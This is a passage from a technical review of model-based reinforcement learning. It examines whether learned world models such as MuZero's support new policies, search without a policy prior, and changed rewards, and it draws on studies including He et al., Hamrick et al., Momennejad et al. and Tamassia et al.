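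Nunley compared two world models. One was a *neural field*, a set of two-dimensional maps in which activity at each point depends on nearby points, so a simulated ball cannot easily jump across the picture. The other followed Ha and Schmidhuber's design and compressed each image into 32 numbers before predicting the next one. Policies trained in the neural field caught 81.5% of real balls and those trained in the compressed model caught 46.0%, compared with 89.0% for policies trained directly on the real physics.

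The two models had comparable prediction losses on this task, and the catch predictor rated their policies about equally during training, so neither measure reflected the difference in real performance. Nunley suggests that sudden jumps in the compressed model's predictions mislead the policy over long simulations. In a separate test with a ball in free flight, the compressed model's predicted ball jumped more than three pixels between frames in 15.4% of sequences, while the neural field's never did. But the compressed model also had about four times the neural field's prediction loss in that test, so the jumps have not been shown to cause the gap in catching.

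Nunley's result agrees with *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), which found that a model's accuracy one step ahead does not always correlate with how well an agent can use it for control. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the few situations that matter for the task.

The catching policy depended on the catch predictor as well as the neural field. The predictor learned from each model's own images, with labels from real physics, so it may have compensated for some of the models' errors. Repeating the procedure with an untrained world model would show how much the predictor can achieve by itself.

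### What a pass shows, and how controls can strengthen it

If a new policy trained in the frozen model works in the real environment, the model and the rest of the simulation were together good enough to train it. The model may still be wrong about states the new policy never visits, or where the task tolerates errors. The original policy can't be compensating for the model's errors, because the experimenter has removed it. The experimenter needs further comparisons to attribute the success to what the model learned.

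One control is to repeat the procedure with an untrained model of the same design. If the new policy still succeeds, the task or the network's structure explains the result. This can happen in the balancing task. A random policy's score is a weaker control, because it shows only that the task requires some skill. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's random policy survived for 210 steps, but that doesn't show how well a controller trained in a random model would do.

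Comparing models of equal size shows whether a result depends on the training objective or on having more parameters. Both models should also learn from the same data, unless the experiment tests the effect of the data. Nunley's neural field had about 50,000 parameters, while the compressed model had 1.7 million. The neural field did better, so extra parameters cannot explain its advantage, but the models also differed in structure in several ways.

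Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, provides a closer comparison in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The main system keeps retraining its world model on the policy's latest games. Kieto froze one model from before this retraining and one from after it, then trained the same starting policy inside each, using the same method and two random seeds. The policy won 53% of its real games before this training, 49.0% after training in the earlier model, and 58.2% after training in the later one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two post-training results runs from 3.5 to 14.7 percentage points.

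The earlier model predicted the rate of tower destruction correctly on its own training games, but overpredicted it by a factor of 1.79 on games played by the final policy. A reuse test can therefore fail because the new policy reaches situations where the model is inaccurate, even if the model has a function in the situations it predicts accurately. Kieto's starting policy had already been trained, so the comparison shows how well each model supports further training rather than learning from scratch.

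**A harder task** makes it less likely that a bad model will succeed by luck. In Kieto's game, an untrained policy won none of 300 games from the side on which the trained policy could win. That side has a large advantage, since the game's built-in opponent always won from it when playing against itself. The world model also had hand-written rules for things like when new units appear. Even so, the policy had to learn from simulated episodes of 1,400 steps with ten heroes acting at once.

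The harder game also made exploitation difficult to detect. In versions of the main system without a safeguard that kept the policy close to an earlier successful one, real wins repeatedly collapsed within a few updates. No metric computed inside the simulation tracked the collapse. Real kills and deaths fell along with wins, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, considers exploitation a worse risk than ordinary prediction error, because optimisation pushes the policy towards a simulator's weaknesses. It recommends checking whether policies rank in the same order in the learned environment as in the real one.

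Larger systems now train policies in learned models on much harder tasks, but they seldom start with a fresh policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4's main network stays frozen while the policy trains in simulation. But the policy has already learned to imitate the recorded players, and the further training penalises it for moving far from that behaviour, so its success depends on those players as well as on the model.

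In robotics, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compares policies trained in seven learned environments on two simulated tasks. All of these policies did better than a baseline trained only on examples, but worse than policies trained in the original simulator. On the bell-clicking task, training in the best learned environment raised the success rate from 43.75% to 75%. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the learned environments completed 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the baseline.

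Freeman and colleagues trained all their new policies on the same reward that had shaped the model, so none of their experiments tested whether the model could be used for a different task. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested testing this by training a model on driving forwards and then using it to learn to drive the track backwards.

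## Evaluating and searching for new policies with MuZero's learned model

In the experiments above, a learned model served as a simulator in which a policy improved over many episodes. MuZero instead uses its model before each move to simulate many sequences of actions from the current position and compare them. This allows two further reuse tests. An experimenter can take a policy that did not collect the model's training data and check whether the model correctly predicts that policy's rewards. The experimenter can also switch off the other trained networks that guide MuZero's search, to test whether the model alone is enough to find good actions.

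### How MuZero trains and uses its model

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built MuZero from three functions. The *representation function* is the encoder, which takes in past observations such as recent Atari frames. The *dynamics function* is the dynamics model, which here also predicts the reward for each action. The *prediction function* takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy, which gives each action a probability.

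Training uses short stretches of recorded play. The representation function encodes the start of the stretch. The dynamics function then receives the actions the agent really took and produces K latent states in a row, with K = 5 in the original experiments. The loss adds up the errors at every step:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖².

Here rₖ, vₖ and pₖ are the reward, value and policy that the network predicts after k simulated steps. The target uₖ is the reward the agent actually received. In Atari games, the value target zₖ is the sum of the next few real rewards plus a value estimate from a later search. The policy target πₖ is the share of the search's simulations that went to each action. The last term keeps the weights small. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce this one loss.

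The loss never compares a latent state with the state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". It is trained only to support predictions of reward, value and policy. The dynamics function is also trained only on actions in the recorded play, so it may learn little about actions that the agent rarely takes.

MuZero plans by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. At each latent state s in the tree, the search follows the action a with the highest

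Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking action a in s. N(s) counts the simulations that have chosen an action in s, and N(s, a) counts those that chose a. P(a | s) is the *policy prior*, the probability that the prediction function assigns to a, and c is about 1.25. When the search reaches an untried action, the dynamics function produces a new latent state and the prediction function estimates its value. After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari games, the agent chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each action. This way of choosing moves is MuZero's behaviour policy. Training brings the prior closer to the behaviour policy, but the two are not the same.

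The prior can strongly restrict the search. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1, that an untried action starts with Q = 0, and that the search has run 100 simulations from the current state. If the prior gives the untried action a probability of 1%, its score is 1.25 × 0.01 × √100, or about 0.13. The search won't try it as long as another action scores higher. With a uniform prior over four actions, the score would be about 3.1, so the search would have tried the action long before. The model could therefore be badly wrong about an action without affecting play, because the prior keeps the search from trying it.

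MuZero's model can look excellent when the prior is in place. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari games, longer searches helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations.

### How accurately the model evaluates policies

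He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model without this support. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task; 30 for one million steps on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft; and 20 for 500,000 steps on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. They saved each agent's weights at several points during training. They used deterministic versions of all three environments because MuZero was designed for deterministic environments.

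To measure accuracy, He and colleagues took a state and a sequence of h actions, and compared the discounted rewards that followed with those the model predicted:

value prediction error = |Σₖ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ γᵏûₖ|, for k from 0 to h − 1.

The real rewards are rₖ, and the predicted rewards are ûₖ. The model receives only the starting state and then works from its own predictions. Suppose the robot reaches the charging dock on its third move, but the model predicts that it arrives on its second move. With γ = 0.9, the true total is 0.81, the predicted total is 0.9, and the error is 0.09.

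To evaluate a policy, they averaged the true and predicted totals over the action sequences the policy would choose, then took the difference between the two averages. The policy chooses its actions in the real environment, and the model receives only the resulting sequence. This is an easier test than training a policy inside the model, where the policy would have to act on the model's own latent states. Errors on different sequences can also cancel in the average. The measure uses only predicted rewards, so errors in MuZero's value estimates do not affect it.

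He and colleagues first evaluated each agent's own behaviour policy, starting from states that this policy visits. They tested horizons up to the number of steps used in training, which was 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. In all three environments, errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data. Strictly, a value-equivalent model could predict rewards at the wrong times and still get the long-run total right. But MuZero's loss also penalises errors in the reward predicted at each step, so the growing errors show that training missed its target.

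Next, they tested every possible action sequence of a fixed length, which was 8 in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, so this gave 256 sequences for each starting state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them and averaged the errors at each rank. In every environment, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to grow clearer with training, possibly because the behaviour policy became more deterministic.

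Many unlikely sequences consist of moves no sensible policy would make, and a model can be wrong about those without much harm. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's behaviour policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies, including better ones. If a model predicts the wrong rewards for a better policy, a longer search in that model may not find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards. The starting states always came from the model's own point in training, so unfamiliar starting positions cannot explain the errors.

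### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues then asked whether a search in the model could find good actions without the policy prior. They replaced the prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. In all their searches, with either prior, they replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts, which take random actions inside the model and add up the predicted rewards. To limit the computation, they let the search look at most 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They also ran the same searches with the true simulator in place of the model, to separate the model's errors from weaknesses of the search method.

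In Cart Pole, searching the learned model with a uniform prior partly worked after some training. But it needed more simulations than the same search in the true simulator, and it levelled off at a much lower score. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

With the trained prior restored, searching with the model did better than following the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations. The improvement was small compared with that from searching with the true simulator. In Breakout, more simulations improved the search, but it never beat the prior alone.

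In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt searches in the learned model more than searches in the true simulator, so the model's errors must account for part of the loss. In Breakout it did not. The failure there is weaker evidence against the model, because the search method may also have contributed.

To find out why the prior helps, He and colleagues took Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps and measured the model's errors on the sequences that the search simulated. With the trained prior, the search stayed closer to the actions that the prior favours, and the errors were smaller than with the uniform prior, where the search tried a wider range of actions.

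They conclude that the prior has two functions. It saves time by directing the search to promising actions, as it does in AlphaZero, and it keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes related theoretical work that treats this kind of search as regularised policy optimisation, in which the search favours actions with high estimated values but is penalised for departing from the prior.

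He and colleagues also speculate about why MuZero plays so well with a model that supports so little planning. The model may serve mainly as a richer representation. Each pass through the dynamics function gives the network more computation for estimating values and policies, much as extra layers would.

The random rollouts make this a harsh test because they include many actions that the behaviour policy would avoid, and the model is least accurate for those. The failures show that the model is not a general simulator for these tasks, but it might still support a search guided by a policy only moderately different from the original. *AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning with learned models, found that even a model with low error on recorded transitions can be poor at comparing the alternatives open to an agent.

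### What planning contributes

The idea that the model is mainly a representation can be checked against an earlier study. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not for others. Their eight tasks were two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated control tasks. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

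| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None; training targets come from looking one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Deeper search during training almost doubled the score, whereas it should have added little if the model were only a representation. Looking just two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. These results fit He and colleagues' finding that the model is most accurate near the current policy. A short search can find a small improvement there, the policy changes, and the model then learns from the new data. Over many rounds, these improvements can add up to a strong policy, even if searching with the model from any single round could not have found it.

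Schrittwieser and colleagues also found evidence that search matters during training. They trained a comparable network on Ms. Pacman to predict action values directly, without search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. However, they changed the training targets as well as removing search, so the comparison does not isolate the model's contribution.

Search in the final test made less difference. In a separate comparison, Hamrick and colleagues found that it raised the score by 7.4 percentage points over using no search. The model could still be useful for choosing actions, since a policy network can learn from earlier searches until more search adds little. Search still helped strongly in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-link arm.

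The size of this benefit depends on how well the policy network has learned. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes tests of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model to control simulated bodies. Its policy network did about as well as its planner on an easier walking task, but did poorly on harder tasks with a humanoid and a dog, where the planner still did well.

Hamrick and colleagues also removed the prior, but in a different way from He and colleagues. They took fully trained agents and replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. The simulator makes no errors and the value network was the only learned component in use, so the errors must have come from the value network. In Sokoban, a search with five simulations tries each of the five possible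 actions once, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. This worked much worse than following the prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes.

The prior therefore hides errors in both the dynamics model and the value network. If an experimenter removed the prior from MuZero and the agent failed, either component could be the cause. He et al. ruled out the value network by using random rollouts, and Hamrick et al. ruled out the dynamics model by using the simulator. These tests showed that each component depended on the prior.

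A better model cannot always make up for the other components. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But scores still levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The search still relied on the value network and the prior, which had not been trained on the new mazes either.

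### Why larger searches can hurt

In the search formula, the prior has less influence as the number of simulations, N, grows. If an action keeps receiving the same share of simulations, the term containing the prior shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 100 times as many simulations, the term is a tenth as large, so the estimated values matter more. If those values are wrong for actions to which the prior gives low probability, more search can make the agent worse.

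Some results fit this account. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, their median score was 4.7 points lower than that of agents with the usual number. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of search sizes in five games. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and in Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. However, larger searches also look further ahead, which gives the model's errors more steps to build up. The experiments do not separate this effect from the weaker influence of the prior.

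Guei and colleagues added a decoder to MuZero to turn its latent states back into images of the game. The decoded predictions became less accurate with each simulated step. In the Atari games, they became much worse beyond the five steps used in training. They were also worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reaches. This resembles He and colleagues' finding that the model is least accurate for unfamiliar behaviour.

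In Gomoku, the search explored moves that the rules forbid, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or continuing after a player had won. The decoded boards became blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game ended.

Guei and colleagues offer another reason MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. The search averages the values of many simulated positions, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. If the true value is 0.5 and two predictions are 0.7 and 0.3, the average equals the true value. In Go, averaging 15 or 30 successive predictions gave much smaller errors than using one. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range.

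They kept the policy prior in every search, so they could not tell whether averaging would be enough without it. Results from He and colleagues suggest that averaging alone often isn't enough, because their searches with a uniform prior also averaged over many simulations and still failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

### Systems with additional training objectives

He and colleagues studied fairly small environments and a loss that covers only reward, value and policy. They warn that their conclusions may not hold for agents with additional losses, such as one for predicting the next latent state. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from less data, has such a loss, which penalises the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the actual next observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that this was the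 most useful of EfficientZero's three changes. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes another successor, UniZero, whose loss adds the same kind of term to MuZero's original three.

Such a loss gives the model feedback even when the reward does not change, which He and colleagues suggest could help it generalise when data are scarce. But this feedback covers only actions in the recorded data. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct observations, its model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of their results did not change. In Guei and colleagues' Atari agents, prediction errors still grew with the number of simulated steps, although the training included both reconstruction and a loss for matching latent states.

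*Dream-MPC* (2026) includes a test similar to He and colleagues' comparison across policies. It uses TD-MPC2 to estimate the value of another agent's policy for making a simulated dog run. TD-MPC2 also learns to predict its next latent state. When trained without its planner, it greatly underestimated the policy's value and gave almost the same estimate for every episode. When trained with the planner, it made smaller errors and was quite accurate for less successful episodes, perhaps because planning had led it to explore more. These estimates depend on the value network as well as the model, so the errors could come from either.

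Designers of such agents have responded by keeping the policy network's behaviour close to the planner's. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) explains that the planner collects the training data, but the value network has to evaluate a different policy, sometimes on actions missing from the data. It therefore keeps the policy near the planner's recorded behaviour. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists three other methods that keep the two close, for example by training the policy to imitate the planner. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) notes the opposite danger, that a planner can exploit errors in the model or value network. Keeping the policy and planner close may improve the agent's score without making its model more accurate for a new policy.

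Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, took five agents whose models learn to reconstruct or predict images, froze the models, and trained new policies inside them. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one agent, STORM, scored 18.7 with its original policy and −21.0 with the new one. Another, DIAMOND, fell from 19.7 to −9.6. The researchers repeated the test with four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and for each agent the new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22. They trained only one copy of each original agent, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the consistent drop suggests that learning to predict images does not by itself make a model reliable for new policies.

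The simulated games looked convincing under the agents' original policies, but when Lu and colleagues let a separately trained policy play in the same models, balls disappeared or changed direction for no reason. One possible explanation is that an agent can use a model that is accurate only for policies close to its current one, as long as the model keeps learning from new data. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. Two of the agents got worse, a third showed a weaker effect, and a fourth did not get worse. For the fifth, the result depended on when they froze the model.

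## Keeping the dynamics model and changing the reward

The experiments on MuZero changed the policy or the search but kept the game's reward. If the reward changes instead, an accurate dynamics model stays correct, but stored values and policies can become useless. Psychologists have used this difference since at least 1981 to work out what an animal has learned. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets the rat eat until it no longer wants the food, and records whether it still presses the lever when no food follows.

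*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews these experiments. After moderate training, rats press the lever less when the reward changes, which suggests that they use knowledge of what the lever produces. After long training, they tend to keep pressing, as if out of habit. In reinforcement learning terms, the first behaviour looks like planning with a model and the second like relying on stored action values. But the lever experiment can't rule out that an animal adjusts to the change without a model that predicts one step at a time.

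### Changing the payouts or the routes

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment on people that can, and Carvalho and colleagues illustrate it with six states, s1 to s6. (These are unrelated to the three states in the earlier value example.) It has three phases:

1. **Learning.** Participants see two sequences. One runs from s1 through s3 to s5, which pays $10. The other runs from s2 through s4 to s6, which pays $1.
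2. **Relearning.** The sequences now begin at s3 or s4, and something has changed. In *reward revaluation*, the payouts swap, so s5 pays $1 and s6 pays $10. In *transition revaluation*, the payouts stay the same but the routes swap, so s3 leads to s6 and s4 leads to s5.
3. **Test.** Participants choose between s1 and s2, which they have not seen since the first phase.

The right answer is s2 after either change. A learner that stores only a value for each starting state gets both wrong, because nothing in the relearning phase updates those values. A learner with a step-by-step model gets both right by following the sequence from s1 to s3 and onwards. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally used both conditions to measure model-based learning.

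In the first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games, in which pictures of faces, scenes and objects stood for the states. They rated their preference between the two starting pictures before and after the payouts or the routes changed. Preferences shifted in the right direction in both cases, but significantly more when the payouts changed. Participants also took longer to answer when the routes changed. In games where nothing changed, preferences hardly moved, so forgetting does not explain the shifts.

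### The successor representation

One kind of learner would handle the new payouts perfectly and miss the new routes completely. It stores a *successor representation*, a table that gives, for each pair of states, how often a given policy will visit the second state after starting in the first. Later visits count for less:

M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(Sₜ = s′ | S₀ = s), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Sₜ is the state after t moves. *Reward Bases*, a paper about learning from several types of reward, derives values from this table in two lines. Let R list the reward in each state, and let T be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy. Then

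V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + …
= (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR,

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the value of a state is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by the expected number of discounted visits to the state that pays it. When the rewards change, the learner multiplies the same table by the new list and has the new values at once, without simulating anything.

State s5 is two moves from s1, so with γ = 0.9, M(s1, s5) = 0.9² = 0.81. M(s2, s6) is also 0.81, while M(s1, s6) and M(s2, s5) are 0. Before the swap, the value of s1 is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the value of s2 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. After the rewards at s5 and s6 are swapped, the same entries of M give the correct new values, 0.81 for s1 and 8.1 for s2.

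After the routes swap, the relearning phase updates the rows for s3 and s4. The table now correctly gives s3 a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and s4 a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the rows for s1 and s2 are out of date, because the learner hasn't visited those states again. The table still links s1 to s5 and values s1 at 8.1. Since s1 leads only to s3, its value should be no more than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| What the learner stores | Choice after the payouts swap | Choice after the routes swap |
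|---|---|---|
| A value for each starting state | s1 (wrong) | s1 (wrong) |
| The successor representation and the reward in each state | s2 | s1 (wrong) |
| Each single transition and the reward in each state | s2 | s2 |

People's answers fell between the last two rows, and Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a stored table with step-by-step planning. A rival explanation is that people only plan step by step but learn new payouts more easily than new routes. The second experiment tested this with 88 participants, who chose their way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, only the payouts changed, but this made a different exit best in one of the middle rooms. Participants corrected their first move less often in this condition than after an ordinary change of payouts, and about as often as after a change of routes. No route had changed, so difficulty in learning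 routes can't be why they made fewer corrections.

A successor representation explains this result, because its entries count visits under the old policy. Suppose that s3 has a second exit to a state s7, which pays nothing, so the learner never uses it and the entry M(s1, s7) is 0. If s7 now pays $100, the learner multiplies this reward by 0 and the value of s1 doesn't change. A learner in s3 might notice the better exit, but one that starts by choosing s2 will never reach s3.

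### What a successful change of reward leaves open

The same ambiguity affects a component taken from a trained network. If an agent adapts quickly to a new reward while the component stays fixed, the component may contain either a dynamics model or long-run predictions for one policy. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish the two by the range of questions each can be used to answer. Given enough computing time, a step-by-step model can be used to answer almost any question about future events. Stored predictions take little computation to use, but they cover only some of these questions.

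Artificial agents can also benefit from a successor representation. Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, trained five agents in three small grid worlds for 10,000 episodes, then moved the goal and trained them for another 10,000. None of the agents planned with a dynamics model; three used a successor representation and two learned action values directly. After the goal moved, the policies of the first three changed sharply within a few episodes, while the other two kept adjusting theirs for much longer.

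The table only partly explains the fast adaptation. The fastest agent also learned when to repeat an action several times, and in the hardest grid world it adapted about 3.5 times as fast as the next best. Sargent and colleagues suggest that the repeated moves carried it far enough from the old goal to find the new one. Agents that did not learn when to repeat actions, including two with a successor representation, did not on average find the best route there. The tables also kept learning after the goal moved, so the experiment did not test a frozen component.

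Transition revaluation would expose a learner of this kind, but the test requires a component that can still learn. A frozen dynamics model would fail because its transitions were out of date. An experimenter can instead put the new reward in a place the old policy avoided, as in the castle experiment. The environment's transitions stay the same, so an accurate dynamics model needs no update, while a table built for the old policy will give wrong values.

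A successor representation does carry some information about single steps. If the table is complete and exact, rearranging the formula for M gives

T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ,

which recovers the one-step transition probabilities under the old policy. These probabilities average over the policy's choices of action. An action that the policy never takes contributes nothing to T, so nobody can recover its effects from the table. He and colleagues found a similar gap in MuZero's model.

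### Separate modules for dynamics and reward

One way to avoid this gap is to train the dynamics model without any reward, on actions chosen at random. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) did this with simulated bodies and then reversed the reward. The experiment resembles the one that a NeurIPS reviewer later suggested to Freeman and colleagues.

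The *dynamics module* has four parts: an encoder, a decoder, a forward model (which this report calls a dynamics model) and an inverse model, which takes two successive latent states and infers the action between them. All four were trained together on 100,000 samples of random movement. The *reward module* contains a policy and a value network, which both take the encoder's latent state as input.

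Zhang and colleagues first rewarded the bodies mainly for moving forward, then multiplied the reward by −1. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a new reward module in the simulated environment. They compared this with A3C, a standard method that learns a policy and a value function without a separate dynamics module. One version of A3C started with the network trained under the original reward, and another started from scratch. The scores below use the original reward scale, so lower is better.

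| Body | Frozen encoder with a new reward module | A3C, starting from the old network | A3C from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −86.3 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| Ant | −908 | −11.8 | 2.2 |

The difference is large, but it is a result about the encoder. After the reward changed, the new policy learned from real experience and took only the encoder's output as input, so the dynamics model was not used. Zhang and colleagues stress that they do not use the model when training policies.

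Much of the difference also existed before the reward changed. On the original forward task, the ant scored 508 with a pre-trained encoder and 24.3 with A3C, whose brittleness Zhang and colleagues discuss. A baseline that can hardly learn the first task gives little information about how well its knowledge transfers to a second. The score of −908 also doesn't show how fast the ant ran backwards, because the original reward includes a penalty for large actions and the reversed reward gives a bonus for them.

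Another experiment shows that learning the dynamics improved the encoder, even though the later policy did not use the dynamics model. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the dynamics module before training it, then trained policies on the original reward. Without the forward model, the ant's score fell from 508 to 281. Without the inverse model it fell to 80.5, and with only the encoder and decoder it was 37.5. Predicting states and inferring actions evidently made the encoder keep information that it lost when trained on reconstruction alone.

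Zhang and colleagues reused the dynamics model itself in a 10-by-10 grid maze. They trained the dynamics module on 25,000 five-step sequences of random moves, then froze the encoder and the forward model and set two new tasks. In the harder one, the goal was in a different room from those used in the earlier training. The agent simulated every three-move sequence in the model before acting, and used a newly trained value network to estimate the reward beyond those three moves. It learned both tasks much faster than A3C. The advantage remained when random moves sometimes replaced the agent's chosen ones, although the model had been trained only on moves that always worked.

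The maze result is evidence that the dynamics model has a function of its own over three steps. The value network supplied everything beyond the third step, and it had to learn the new task from real rewards.

### Predicting reward through named properties

Zhang and colleagues' agents had to discover each new reward by trying actions. When a person can already state the new reward, such as "be at the centre of the bottom-left room", a world model that could take the statement as input would save the agent this work. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) built such a model in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*.

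They started from DreamerV3, an earlier agent in the family of Dreamer 4. Its world model learns to reconstruct images, predict its next latent state, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode continues. In DreamerV3, ordinary networks compute the last two predictions directly from the latent state. Tamassia and colleagues split each of these computations into two stages. A network first estimates a few named properties of the state, which they call symbols, such as the agent's coordinates. A formula supplied by the user then turns the symbols into a reward. If z is the latent state and q the symbols, the predicted probability of a reward r is

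P(r | z) = Σ_q P(r | q) · P(q | z).

The network supplies P(q | z) and the user's formula supplies P(r | q). For example, suppose the model simulates a few moves and predicts a 90% chance that the robot is in column 4 and, independently, an 80% chance that it is in row 2. If the dock is at column 4, row 2, the predicted chance of reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To move the dock, the user changes two numbers in the formula. The encoder, the dynamics model and the network that estimates the coordinates stay the same.

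The symbols need to contain only what the reward depends on. In the grid worlds, they are the agent's coordinates. They omit the direction the agent faces, which it needs to know to move but which doesn't affect the reward. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the symbols give the positions of the boxes but not the player's position. All other information stays in the latent state.

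Training on reward alone may not give the symbols their intended meaning, so Tamassia and colleagues compared three levels of supervision. With *full supervision*, the model receives the true symbols for every state it visits. With *partial supervision*, it receives them only in selected places, such as the centre of each room. With *no supervision*, the symbols can mean anything that produces the right rewards on the training task.

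The experiments used five environments. Two are versions of MiniGrid, which has four rooms seen from above. The rooms are 3-by-3 in the small version and 5-by-5 in the large one. Two more are versions of MiniWorld, which has four rooms in three dimensions that the agent sees from its own position. The large version has shorter steps and smaller turns, so the agent needs more actions to reach a goal. The fifth is a Sokoban puzzle with three boxes. In all five, the agent earns a reward only when it completes the task. During training in the room environments, the goal was always in the top-right room.

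### New goals without further training

In the strictest test, the agents received a new formula and no further training. The new formula put the goal in the bottom-left room or gave the boxes new targets. Before each move, the agents planned with a tree search limited to 256 expansions. Tamassia and colleagues made the room tasks harder by starting the agent further from the goal, and the Sokoban task harder by requiring the agent to move all the boxes instead of one. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with full supervision first and partial supervision second.

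| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small | 100 / 100 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 67 |
| MiniGrid, large | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 22 / 44 |
| MiniWorld, small | 78 / 89 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 67 |
| MiniWorld, large | 89 / 44 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sokoban | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 67 |

Each figure comes from only nine episodes, three for each of three trained models, so small differences mean little. In the small MiniWorld, for example, the fully supervised models did better on the medium task than on the easy one.

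Across all tasks, the fully supervised models succeeded in 75.6% of episodes and the partially supervised ones in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most of the failures are probably due to the search. With three possible actions, 256 expansions cover every sequence only about four or five moves ahead, and the search had no value network to estimate what came after. If the goal is further away, the search may find no reward to guide its choice of move.

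When the fully supervised models solved the hard Sokoban task, they also took an average of 72.5 more moves than necessary. An agent can wander until the solution comes within reach of its search, so these successes show that the model can recognise and complete a nearby solution, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict a long sequence of moves.

### Training a new policy for the new reward

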